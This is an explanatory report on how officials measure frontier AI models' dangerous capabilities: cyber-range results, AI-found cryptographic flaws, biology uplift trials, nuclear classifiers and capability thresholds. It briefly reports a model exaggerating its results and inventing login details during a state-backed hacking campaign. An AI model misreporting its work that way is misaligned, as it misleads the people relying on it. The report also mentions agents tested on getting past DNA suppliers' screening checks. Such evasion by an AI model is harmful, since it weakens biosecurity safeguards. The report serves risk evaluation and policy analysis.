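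UK AISI builds cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks with weaknesses that let an attacker move from one machine to the next. Its first, The Last Ones, imitates the network of a small, weakly defended company. The attack takes 32 steps, from initial reconnaissance to full control. The institute estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete them, but this is only an estimate, so comparisons with human speed are rough.

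Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on April 7, 2026, was the first model to complete The Last Ones, a 32-step cyber range. It finished in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. The next-best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview could not complete a second range, Cooling Tower, which includes the kind of equipment that controls physical machinery. It got stuck in the ordinary office computers on the way to that equipment, so the test did not show whether it could attack the machinery.

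The institute concluded that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own once someone gave it access. It did not extend that conclusion to well-defended networks. The ranges had no active defenders, few defensive tools, and no penalty for setting off an alarm, so they were easier to attack than many real targets.

GPT-5.5 soon became the second model to complete The Last Ones. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* describes the institute's explanation that hacking ability increasingly comes as a by-product of general progress in programming and working independently. If that is right, a government can't prevent dangerous cyber models by asking developers not to train them for hacking. In May the institute tested a newer version of Mythos Preview. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026)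 reports that it completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. The rise from three to six on The Last Ones could be luck, because three successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. Completing Cooling Tower for the first time is better evidence of progress.

Some people thought that Anthropic had exaggerated Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviews the public evidence and reports one of the sceptics' main points, that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber tests. This is a good reason not to treat Mythos as unique but a poor reason to worry less about it, since the risk is hardly lower when two companies have the same dangerous ability. Anthropic released a modestly better successor, Mythos 5, on June 9, and the US government restricted it the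 same month.

### The hardened network

The next range, Zero Energy, took five months to design, build and secure. It simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. The US security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, helped review the design. Unlike earlier ranges, Zero Energy had no way in planted by its builders, and it followed many of the practices that security experts recommend. The institute told the models to take administrative control of the research part of the network and gave them no other guidance.

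UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on December 1, reports that both models succeeded in every completed run. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the numbers of runs and adds that the fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

| Reported | Model | Range | Complete solutions | Median time | Median cost |
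|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | | |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Cooling Tower | None | | |
| May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 | | |
| May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 | | |
| December 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None | | |
| December 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
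| December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Twelve successes in twelve attempts would be very unlikely if the true success rate were much below three in four, so luck is not a plausible explanation this time. The models also formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools, which the institute had not seen in its earlier ranges. Its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer".

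The test was easier than the institute intended. A mistake in the network's set-up let the models skip a stage of the attack by reaching protected machines without first breaking into the outer ones. One Windows security feature was off because it did not work well in the simulation, and the machines lacked updates from September 2026 onwards. The network had automatic protection software but no human or AI security team to notice an intruder and respond.

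A real network with a security team can sometimes behave much like a test network without one. The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, runs practice attacks on real organisations, and The Hacker News' *CISA Red Team Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs, One Detected Nothing* (2026) describes two of them. CISA's testers gained deep access to both networks, and only one of the two security teams detected and contained the first intrusion. Two organisations are too few to estimate how often this happens.

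Other features of Zero Energy probably made it harder to attack than a real company's network. It had no employees to make mistakes and no forgotten old systems. It was also small and ran entirely on the company's own machines, whereas most organisations now rely on cloud services. It's unclear whether that difference made it easier or harder to attack. The comparison between models is the most reliable result, because GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the same range and made no progress.

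UK AISI said the results support OpenAI's decision to rate both models "Critical" for cyber capability. OpenAI gives that rating to a model that can do either of two things without human help. The first is to find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, real and critical systems. The second is to devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal. Zero Energy resembles the second, although its goal was narrow and its target simulated. It provides much less evidence about the first. The US government uses its own cyber threshold, which is classified. The NCSC responded on the day of publication with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), which tells all organisations that the risk calculation has changed.

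### Weaknesses in cryptography

None of these tests measures a model's ability to break cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages secret and proves who sent them. A company can repair a flaw in its own network, but a flaw in a widely used cryptographic method endangers everyone who relies on it, including banks, armed forces and embassies, and replacing the method can take years. Someone who finds such a flaw can also use it without being noticed, because a forged signature that passes every check looks like a real one.

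HAWK was a proposed method for digital signatures, which let a computer confirm that a message or software update comes from its supposed sender. According to Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026), a team that included researchers in Leiden and Amsterdam designed it to withstand future quantum computers. It was a candidate in a public NIST competition. On July 28, 2026, Anthropic announced in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) that researchers using Mythos Preview had found a much better way to attack HAWK.

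The attack halves the effective strength of HAWK's keys, according to The Next Web's *Claude found mathematical flaws in two cryptographic algorithms*. Cryptographers measure strength in bits, and each added bit doubles the attacker's work. Halving a key's strength from 128 bits to 64 therefore cuts the steps needed to break it from about 2^128 to about 2^64, which is about 18 billion billion times fewer. Experts had reviewed HAWK for years without noticing the flaw.

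Mythos needed about 60 hours and $100,000 of computing. The Quantum Insider's *AI Finds New Weaknesses in Cryptographic Algorithms, Anthropic Says* (2026) reports that the humans mainly managed the project and checked calculations, and contributed little cryptographic expertise. This is the worrying part for a security official, because such expertise used to be scarce and intelligence agencies held much of it.

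The flaw in HAWK caused no damage because no working product depended on the scheme, and HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day, as PostQuantum.com reported. The competition is also meant to expose flaws, and researchers completely broke one earlier candidate in about an hour on a laptop. Anthropic's second result was a faster attack on a deliberately weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher, and it doesn't threaten the full version. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a commentary on a cryptography blog, rates the two findings as very different in quality. Still, a hostile state that spent the same 60 hours attacking a method already in use would probably not have published what it found.

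### What real attackers do with AI

Company reports are one source of evidence about real attacks, because a developer can see what its customers ask for. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group backed by the Chinese state had used its coding tool, Claude Code, against about 30 organisations and got into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80% to 90% of the work. It also said the model sometimes exaggerated its results or invented login details, so the hackers could not simply trust it. Outsiders can't easily check such an account, and a developer can't see what attackers do with a model they run on their own machines.

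The NCSC has a wider view, and its account changed quickly in the autumn of 2026. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that in September software makers were issuing updates at a record rate, but nobody had observed a comparable rise in attacks. Officials were still saying much the same on November 3. Three weeks later, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) describes the NCSC reporting "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The statements are compatible if attackers are mostly using AI for work they used to do by hand, or the evidence may have taken a while to arrive.

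These attacks were very different from what the Astra models did in Zero Energy. The NCSC said that the attackers exploited no new weaknesses, and that their tools didn't let them do anything a typical attacker couldn't. They combined freely available attack software with cheap open-weight models or model access from illegal resellers. AI made their attacks faster, more persistent and cheaper to run.

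The best models in a test are ahead of the models that criminals actually use, and it matters how long that lead lasts. In 2025, open-weight models were 6 to 10 months behind the frontier in cyber tests by the UK's AI Security Institute. By July 2026 the institute had found a shorter lag, but it warned that this did not predict whether open-weight models would repeat the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made. If the 2025 lag still held, then by the summer or early autumn of 2027 anyone could download a model capable of beating Zero Energy.

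In a forecast running to 2028, NCSC analysts consider it "highly likely" that someone will use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on Britain's critical infrastructure, and they expect China and Russia to use AI routinely in their cyber operations (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). On British intelligence analysts' scale, "highly likely" means roughly an 80% to 90% chance. NCSC's *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion* explains that its assessments combine classified intelligence with industry knowledge, academic work and public sources, so outsiders can see the conclusion but only part of the evidence.

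In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC judges that AI is unlikely to change what hostile actors want and highly likely to increase their speed, scale and efficiency. These actors were already busy. Computer Weekly's *Hostile states launched 200 attacks on UK infrastructure in five months* reports the NCSC's count for January to May 2026, which covers attacks of all kinds, with or without AI.

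### Why defenders gain too

Defenders already use the same ability to find and repair flaws in their own systems. The maintainers of Linux, the operating system that runs much of the internet, fixed more than a thousand vulnerabilities in one month in autumn 2026. The British government tried frontier AI on its own networks in a four-week pilot called Project DROMOS, then extended the work to live systems and found hundreds of possible security problems, some critical. The government is also spending £70 million on a centre that will look for weaknesses across the economy and £60 million on the first phase of Cyber Shield, a national network of defensive AI agents.

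The NCSC has given two answers to the disputed question of whether this leaves defenders better off. Its annual report expects the "structural advantage" to stay with defenders, because they own the network, can watch everything in it, and can change it, though they will have to invest to realise this advantage. But Dave Chismon, one of the agency's chief technology officers, argued in September that attackers gain more for now, because defenders can't yet use AI as freely. He cited a maxim of the security researcher Halvar Flake, that attackers have technical problems while defenders have political ones. For example, a thief can let an agent loose on a hospital's network without caring what it breaks, but the hospital has to check which machines are keeping patients alive before it lets an agent change anything.

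The two answers are consistent if Chismon is describing the present and the annual report is describing a future that someone still has to pay for, which could be expensive. Willison (2026), in *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now*, relays an argument by Drew Breunig, who noticed that Mythos did better in UK AISI's tests the more tokens it could use. If that continues, Breunig argues, defenders will have to spend more on finding flaws than attackers spend on exploiting them. The prospect is bleak for a small company facing a rich state, but less so for software shared by millions of people, because they can split the cost of the search and one repair protects them all.

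Officials and developers can give defenders a head start over attackers. Anthropic did this with Mythos Preview, withholding it from general release while spending more than $100 million on an effort to secure the world's most critical software. A head start helps only if people install the repairs, and the NCSC finds that even hackers linked to hostile states often get in through flaws for which an update already exists.

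## How do officials judge whether a model helps someone build a biological, chemical or nuclear weapon?

Officials can't ask a volunteer to build a biological, chemical or nuclear weapon to find out whether a model helps, so they rely on substitutes such as written questions, plans that nobody carries out, and laboratory work with harmless materials. The tests closest to the real task provide the strongest evidence, but they are also the slowest and most expensive. Cyber tests don't need such substitutes, because officials can let a model carry out a whole attack on a network that nobody depends on.

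*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes extra knowledge from "real uplift", which is help that lets an untrained person do skilled work competently. The researchers work at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons for the US government. They argue that a laboratory task used as a stand-in for making a weapon must be safe even when a beginner gets it wrong. Few people should be able to complete it without AI, because otherwise the model could add little help. It should also resemble what a particular kind of attacker would do, with equipment that attacker could get. These requirements are hard to meet together, because a task that closely resembles making a weapon is rarely safe for a beginner.

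### Written tests against experts

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has two private sets of more than 280 open-ended questions each, one on biology and one on chemistry. Experts with doctorates or similar experience scored 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, models first outscored the biologists in early 2024 and have since scored up to 60% higher than them, or about 61%. On questions about biology experiments that had gone wrong, experts scored 44% and the best models scored almost twice that.

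Other exams show similar gaps. The Virology Capabilities Test asks about specialised laboratory problems. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) reports that virologists correctly answered 22.1% of the questions in their own fields. The leading model scored 43.8%. In April 2026, SecureBio, a US non-profit that tests models for biological risks, found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 outscored every human expert on its written tests.

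Written tests are easy enough to run before every release, and a low score is reassuring if it reflects the model's full ability. A high score is harder to interpret because specialists wrote the questions, and a beginner whose experiment has failed may not know enough to ask a good one.

To deal with this, evaluators can give the questions to beginners and let some of them use a model. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) did so with eight sets of computer-based tasks. Novices with only the internet got about 5% right, and novices who also had AI got just over 17%. The study describes this as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is a ratio of odds, and the share of right answers was about three and a half times as high. On the Virology Capabilities Test, the novices with AI averaged 27.7%, better than the virologists but well below the leading model on its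 own. The novices may not have used that same model, but beginners seem to get less out of a model than it can do on its own.

### Planning exercises

RAND, an American research institute, ran the best-known early exercise in 2024. It had 36 people with varying expertise plan a large biological attack, some with a chatbot and others with only the internet. The chatbot made little difference to the quality of the plans. The chatbots were public versions that sometimes refused to help, so the exercise partly measured their safeguards.

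OpenAI reduced the problem of refusals in its 2024 trial by using a research version of its model that refused less. The trial had 100 participants, half of them biologists with doctorates and half students. With AI, the biologists scored 0.88 points higher on a 10-point accuracy scale and the students 0.25 points higher, but neither difference was statistically significant. Refusals therefore probably don't fully explain RAND's result, and the models of the time may not have been much help.

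Company trials in 2025 found that models helped more. In March, Anthropic reported that novices planned somewhat better with its model, though even the best plan contained mistakes that would have made it fail. Later that year, its system card for Claude Opus 4.5 (a company's report on a new model's abilities and risks) said that biologists with doctorates did 1.97 times as well on a virology task with the model as with the internet alone. A 2026 trial of 33 such biologists, described in the system card for Mythos Preview, found average scores of 0.64 with AI and 0.37 without, a statistically significant difference. The graders still did not consider any plan fully workable.

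These trials used different tasks and graders, so they are a poor measure of how fast models improved. They also depend on experts' opinions about whether a plan would work, since nobody can try it. UK AISI went slightly further by testing some AI-written laboratory instructions in a real laboratory, where they proved feasible. In its study of non-experts writing instructions for recovering a virus, the 4.7-fold increase in odds had a confidence interval (the range of effects that fit the data reasonably well) of 2.8 to 7.9, so even the low end is a large effect.

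In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, also published by RAND, Brent and McKelvey (2025) use examples to argue that models can already guide motivated users in developing biological weapons. The examples are evidence of what models will tell a user, but much weaker evidence that the user could then carry out the work, which only a laboratory trial can test.

### Laboratory trials of novices

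The Los Alamos team ran a pilot with ten employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory. Each had to put a gene into common laboratory bacteria and get them to produce a harmless protein. Three of the five who could use both OpenAI's o1 model and the internet succeeded on the first attempt, compared with one of the five who had only the internet. If AI made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least that large in favour of the o1 group about one time in four. Staff also helped participants who got stuck, and the paper's totals after a second attempt don't add up.

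*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger trial, held in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. Active Site, a research organisation, recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to complete tasks that together modelled the production of a virus from its genetic sequence, using harmless materials. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters for dangerous requests switched off, and the other 76 to use only the internet.

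The participants received only safety training and a four-hour lesson on using AI. They had to work out the procedures themselves and choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The assessors did not know which group each sample came from.

Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the core sequence of tasks. More people in the AI group succeeded at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), but the difference was just short of statistical significance. The AI group also got further through most of the procedures. When the researchers pooled the results afterwards, they estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

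| Trial | Participants | Task | Result | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, 2024 | 36 people of mixed expertise | Plan an attack | Little difference | Not significant |
| OpenAI, 2024 | 50 biologists and 50 students | Answer planning questions | Accuracy up 0.88 points (biologists) and 0.25 (students), out of 10 | Not significant |
| Los Alamos, 2025 | 10 novices | Work with bacteria | 3 of 5 with AI, 1 of 5 without | Too few people to tell |
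| Active Site, 2025 | 153 novices | Model the production of a virus | 4 of 77 with AI, 5 of 76 without | Ratio of 0.79, 95% interval 0.24 to 2.62 |
| Anthropic, 2026 | 33 biologists | Write a plan | Score of 0.64 with AI, 0.37 without | Significant |

None of these trials involved chemical weapons. The public evidence on those is thinner and comes mainly from written tests such as UK AISI's.

### How a trial can miss an effect that matters

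It would be easy to read the Active Site result as proof that the models didn't help, but the numbers don't support that. The measured uplift was slightly negative:

Uplift = 5.2% − 6.6% = −1.4 percentage points

To see how much chance could have shifted this figure, a statistician calculates its standard error from the two success rates and the sizes of the two groups:

Standard error = √(0.052 × 0.948 / 77 + 0.066 × 0.934 / 76) ≈ 0.038, or 3.8 points

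The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, from about −9 to +6 percentage points. At the upper end, AI would nearly double the success rate, from 6.6% to almost 13%. If 1,000 people tried, about 60 more would succeed, an increase security officials would take seriously. This formula is somewhat crude when so few people succeed. The paper's method gives a ratio of success rates as high as 2.62, so the effect could be larger still.

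The trial was too small because the tasks were harder than its designers expected. They had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the rate they saw in the internet group, a model that doubled the odds of success would have produced a significant result only 36% of the time, and one that tripled the odds would have done so 73% of the time.

The trial did show that very large effects are unlikely, at least for beginners using models from mid-2025. This is useful because forecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* said they would associate a fivefold uplift in a future version of the trial with a doubled chance of a human-caused outbreak.

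Larger and more frequent trials would help, but developers can replace a model before a long study of it is published. The Active Site trial ended in August 2025, and developers had replaced the models it tested by the time the results came out in February 2026. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* recommends a new trial every six months and says the main obstacle is finding capable people to run them. Developers act without waiting for trial results. OpenAI had already treated its ChatGPT Agent as having "High" biological capability without definitive evidence, which NTI's *Risky Business* praises as precautionary.

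### Why high scores helped so little at the bench

Part of the explanation is that the beginners could not use the models' information. Hong and colleagues point out that an expert can ask a precise question and spot a bad answer, while a novice may be unable to do either. Some of the work also depends on knowledge that is easier to show than to describe, such as what healthy cells look like. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Over the eight weeks, participants with AI came to think it was less useful, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

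UK AISI says that in its unpublished laboratory studies, novices succeeded at hard tasks with AI, and those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. It doesn't give numbers or say how a comparison group did. Keen and capable participants may have used the model more, in which case the link is weak evidence that the model helped. In the Active Site trial, heavier use did not clearly predict success at growing cells.

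The models also gave a lot of bad advice. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) re-examined the Active Site participants' chats and notebooks. One task required participants to choose the right pieces of DNA on a computer before assembling them by hand. Only 29 people in the AI group had chosen both the right pieces and a method that could work. The original analysis had recorded 56 as requesting the right pieces, of whom 12 succeeded, which made poor manual technique seem to be the main problem. But many of the 56 had also requested wrong pieces and then used those.

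On that count, 12 of 29 people succeeded at the practical part, or 41%, rather than 12 of 56, or 21%. The 29 may also have been better than the rest at practical work, so 41% is probably too high for the whole group. Still, the reanalysis suggests that much of the failure happened at the computer, where AI is improving fastest, rather than in the laboratory. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and cope better with badly worded questions. They think a new trial could find more uplift, but this is untested.

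*ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi et al., 2026) tested AI agents on programming laboratory robots, designing DNA for assembly, and getting past the checks that DNA suppliers make on orders. Every agent beat the median human expert on all three tasks. In three laboratory experiments, a robot following one model's instructions assembled DNA correctly. Automation could remove some of the practical barrier for anyone with access to a robot, because the robot does manual work, such as pipetting, that a person would otherwise have to learn.

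SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* describes "meaningful expert uplift", but says a human is still needed. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* describes a set of 100 tasks on interpreting raw laboratory data, which the company added in November 2026. Turner's *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) reports that OpenAI also included a simulated laboratory workflow with harmless organisms in its assessment of GPT-6.2. These tests are better stand-ins for laboratory work than exam questions, but a simulated experiment can only go wrong in ways its programmers anticipated.

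### Is practical skill the real barrier?

Sceptics argue that, for most people, a lack of information was never the obstacle to making these weapons. For a nuclear weapon, the obstacle is the fissile material (enriched uranium or plutonium), which governments guard. The starting materials for biological weapons, however, are common in nature and the equipment is ordinary, according to Romero-Severson and colleagues, who consider skill one of the main barriers. Much of that skill is "tacit knowledge", know-how that people pick up through practice and find hard to write down.

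*The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026), by scientists at SecureBio, is the fullest reply to sceptics. It says they lump together skills that take very different amounts of time to learn. Basic techniques take days to learn with a teacher and weeks without one, while diagnosing an undocumented failure takes years of experience. The paper argues that the simplest route to causing harm needs only the basic skills, which many people have, including the 7,500 students who enter an international biological engineering competition each year.

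The results of the Active Site trial partly support both sides. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory, a list of materials that included the right ones, and eight weeks of near-daily practice, yet about 94% of them failed to complete the core tasks. This counts against the view that a few weeks are enough. But more than half of the internet-only group learned to grow cells, which the designers had expected to be difficult. The evidence so far suggests that individual techniques are less of a barrier than the sceptics think, but that carrying them out in sequence is hard.

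A real attacker would face difficulties that the trial left out, such as obtaining materials, setting up a laboratory and combining the separate steps into one project. But the attacker might also have years instead of weeks, and might not be a beginner.

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that people with some university training could gain more from models than novices, because they ask better questions and can judge the answers. *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses* argues that how much models help novices is probably the wrong thing to measure, since experts will reach dangerous abilities first. In September 2026, Anthropic reported five worrying uses of Claude in biology, and the users were scientists (Gounder, 2026, *Anthropic report*). Five cases from one company don't show how much the model helped or how common such users are, but they do suggest that assessors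 should not focus only on undergraduates.

Testing experts in a laboratory is harder than testing novices. Experts can already do the routine tasks, so a model can't improve their results much unless the tasks are made harder, and harder tasks are often closer to dangerous work. GovAI recommends that researchers start piloting laboratory trials with experts now. So far, the evidence on experts comes mostly from written plans, where the gains have been larger.

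### Who is allowed to know the right answer?

A company can hire virologists to mark a model's biology test, but it can't easily get a nuclear test marked because the US government keeps much of what it knows about nuclear weapon design secret. The company's staff may not be able to tell whether an answer is a textbook fact, a mistake or a secret. Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2025) quotes Anthropic as saying that the sensitivity of nuclear information makes such testing "challenging for a private company acting alone".

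Anthropic therefore turned to the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Energy Department that maintains the country's nuclear weapons. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* reported in November 2024 that the agency was testing Claude. The tests ran on cloud servers approved for Top Secret information, according to Briefly's *Anthropic Has a Plan to Keep Its AI From Building a Nuclear Weapon*, a summary of a WIRED article. Officials with security clearances could ask questions there and judge the answers without making either public.

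In August 2025 the NNSA and the company announced that they had also built a classifier, a program that sorts conversations about nuclear subjects into harmless and worrying ones. According to FedScoop, a news site about government technology, the NNSA provided a list of warning signs, the developers tested the classifier on more than 300 artificial prompts, and the NNSA checked whether it had sorted them correctly. This presumably let the company learn which conversations to stop without learning the secrets that made them dangerous.

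Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI* reports that the classifier was 96% accurate in early tests. On 300 prompts that would mean about a dozen mistakes, and it matters whether those were false alarms or missed dangers. Prompts written for a test may also be easier to classify than those from a physicist trying to hide his intent. Anthropic has used the classifier on real conversations and says early results suggest it works well. The company planned to offer the approach to other companies through the Frontier Model Forum.

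Some people doubt that any of this is needed. According to Briefly's summary, WIRED's article included the objection that the original nuclear science is 80 years old and that North Korea built a bomb without a chatbot. This is a good argument against worrying about amateurs, who have no uranium. It is less convincing for a government that has the material but is stuck on the design, because one correct answer could save it years.

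Less is secret in biology, since most of the science is in public journals. Developers still want help from the state, and OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* describes working with CAISI, UK AISI and Los Alamos. UK AISI also works closely with defence science agencies, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025). UK AISI doesn't publish the details of its most dangerous test tasks because they could help an attacker, so outside biologists can't check whether it is testing the right things.

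## How do governments decide that a model is too capable?

Governments and developers usually decide when to act on a model's capabilities by setting a threshold. If a model passes it, the developer has to notify officials, add safeguards or hold the model back. The threshold can be an amount of training computation, a level of ability or an estimate of risk. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the University of California, Berkeley, finds that these three measures differ widely in how well they indicate risk and how easy they are to apply.

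### Training computation

A compute threshold is based on the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Biden's Executive Order 14110, which Trump has since revoked, set it at 10^26 operations. Developers training models above that threshold had to tell the government about their training plans, security and red-teaming results. The threshold was only 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences, so the order covered some small genetic models that the general threshold would have missed. The EU's AI Act, as passed in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. A developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the European Commission can add models that fall below the threshold.

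A common rule of thumb gives the size of a training run:

Training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens of training text

Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens would take about 9 × 10^24 operations, just under the European threshold. Doubling the parameters would raise this to 1.8 × 10^25, which is over the European threshold but less than a fifth of the old American one.

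Compute is easy to measure because developers pay for it and can estimate it before training starts. Measuring it doesn't require anyone to write dangerous test questions, and a model can't lower the figure by underperforming. But Raman and colleagues note that there is no standard way to count compute, so two developers might disagree about whether to include, say, the computation that produced artificial training data.

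The amount of compute used to train a model is a poor guide to how dangerous it is, so it is better used for choosing which models to test. Training methods improve, so the same ability takes less compute each year. Two models trained with the same amount can also have very different abilities if one was trained mostly on novels and the other on software. The total also leaves out anything done after training, including the extra tokens that improved results in UK AISI's network tests.

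### Measured capability

A capability threshold is defined by something a model can do, such as breaking into a well-defended network without human help. It reflects the danger much more directly, but officials can only check it once the model exists, and the result depends on how good the test is. Raman and colleagues call capability an imperfect proxy for risk because it leaves out how many people would misuse the ability and how often they would succeed.

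Officials also need a rule for uncertain results. Raman and colleagues describe two: a model can pass if the average estimate of its uplift is below the threshold, or only if the upper end of the confidence interval is below it. In the Active Site laboratory trial, the estimated uplift was −1.4 percentage points, but the upper end of the interval was about +6. If a government had set the threshold at 5 points, the models would have passed under the first rule and failed under the second. Raman and colleagues sensibly recommend a larger study when the interval overlaps the threshold, though this is slow.

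### The text of Executive Order 14409

Trump's order of June 2, 2026, sets a capability threshold only for cyberattacks. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave officials 60 days to develop "a classified benchmarking process" for models' advanced cyber abilities. It also required them to determine the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles signals intelligence, makes the determination after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and others.

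The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) interprets this as letting the NSA director set the standard and judge models against it, with no outside check for mistakes. The wording supports that interpretation, because "such a determination" follows a sentence about both the threshold and the designation.

The order also told officials to design a voluntary framework in which developers can ask whether a model they are working on is covered, give the government access to it for up to 30 days, and help choose the "trusted partners" who will get it early. These partners are defenders, who might include power companies or banks. The 30 days come before the release to them, not before the release to the public.

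The order doesn't require the developer of a covered model to add safeguards or delay its release, and under section 3(c), nothing in that section authorises a mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Another part of the order directs CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate, so a model's dangerous ability is partly a reason to get it to defenders sooner. Section 3(c) also preserves the government's powers under other laws, which mattered later that month when the government restricted Anthropic's Mythos 5.

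The Congressional Research Service identifies three ways the voluntary design could miss a dangerous model: a major developer might decline to take part, the criteria might be too narrow, or the review might be too short. The 30-day review is long enough to run an existing test (GPT-6.2 Astra typically beat UK AISI's Zero Energy range in under a day) but far too short to build a new one (Zero Energy took five months to build).

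### The unpublished framework

A White House official said its AI framework was complete by the August deadline, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The White House did not publish the framework, so most of what outsiders know comes from unnamed people who attended meetings about it.

Axios' *Scoop* (August 4, 2026) reports that the framework defines a covered frontier model as a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. Its sources said that neither "state-of-the-art" nor "national security risk" was clearly defined. If they are right, the framework could cover more models than the order, because a model that helped with biological weapons would pose a national security risk even if it had no cyber ability. During the 30 days, only certain employees would be allowed to use the model, which would stay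 in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who had access. Officials encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release. This makes the test more realistic but leaves the developer less time to fix any problems the testers find.

Companies at the early-August meeting could not scan or photograph the document, and Axios' second *Scoop* (2026), from September, says they were relying on memory. One source summarised the definition as the government telling industry "you know what I mean". That might work for a few large companies that talk to officials every week, but a newcomer has no way to know what officials mean. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that smaller and open-source developers fear the framework will favour closed models that can call themselves government-approved.

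The framework reportedly excludes open models and says that nothing in it should be read as restricting them after release. One practical reason is that it depends on developers' cooperation. In Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), the lobbyist Joseph Hoefer says it "was never going to be the right tool" for Chinese open models such as Kimi K3 or Qwen. The need for cooperation explains why the framework can't reach Chinese developers, but American companies also publish weights and could submit a model first. Testing before release is arguably more valuable for an open-weight model than for a closed one, because the developer can't withdraw the weights afterwards. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* predicts that the exclusion will be harder to defend as open models approach the abilities of closed ones.

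Attempts to obtain the framework's text have mostly failed. Protect Democracy, an American non-profit, sued under the Freedom of Information Act on September 1, according to its *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026). *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) reports that the government soon handed over 132 pages with nearly everything of substance blacked out. The two sides reached an agreement in September, but the Office of the National Cyber Director later declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The framework does not appear to have been published by early December. The White House had also told CAISI in June to stop publishing its evaluations, according to The Standing's *White House orders federal AI-testing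 unit CAISI to stop publishing model evaluations* (2026).

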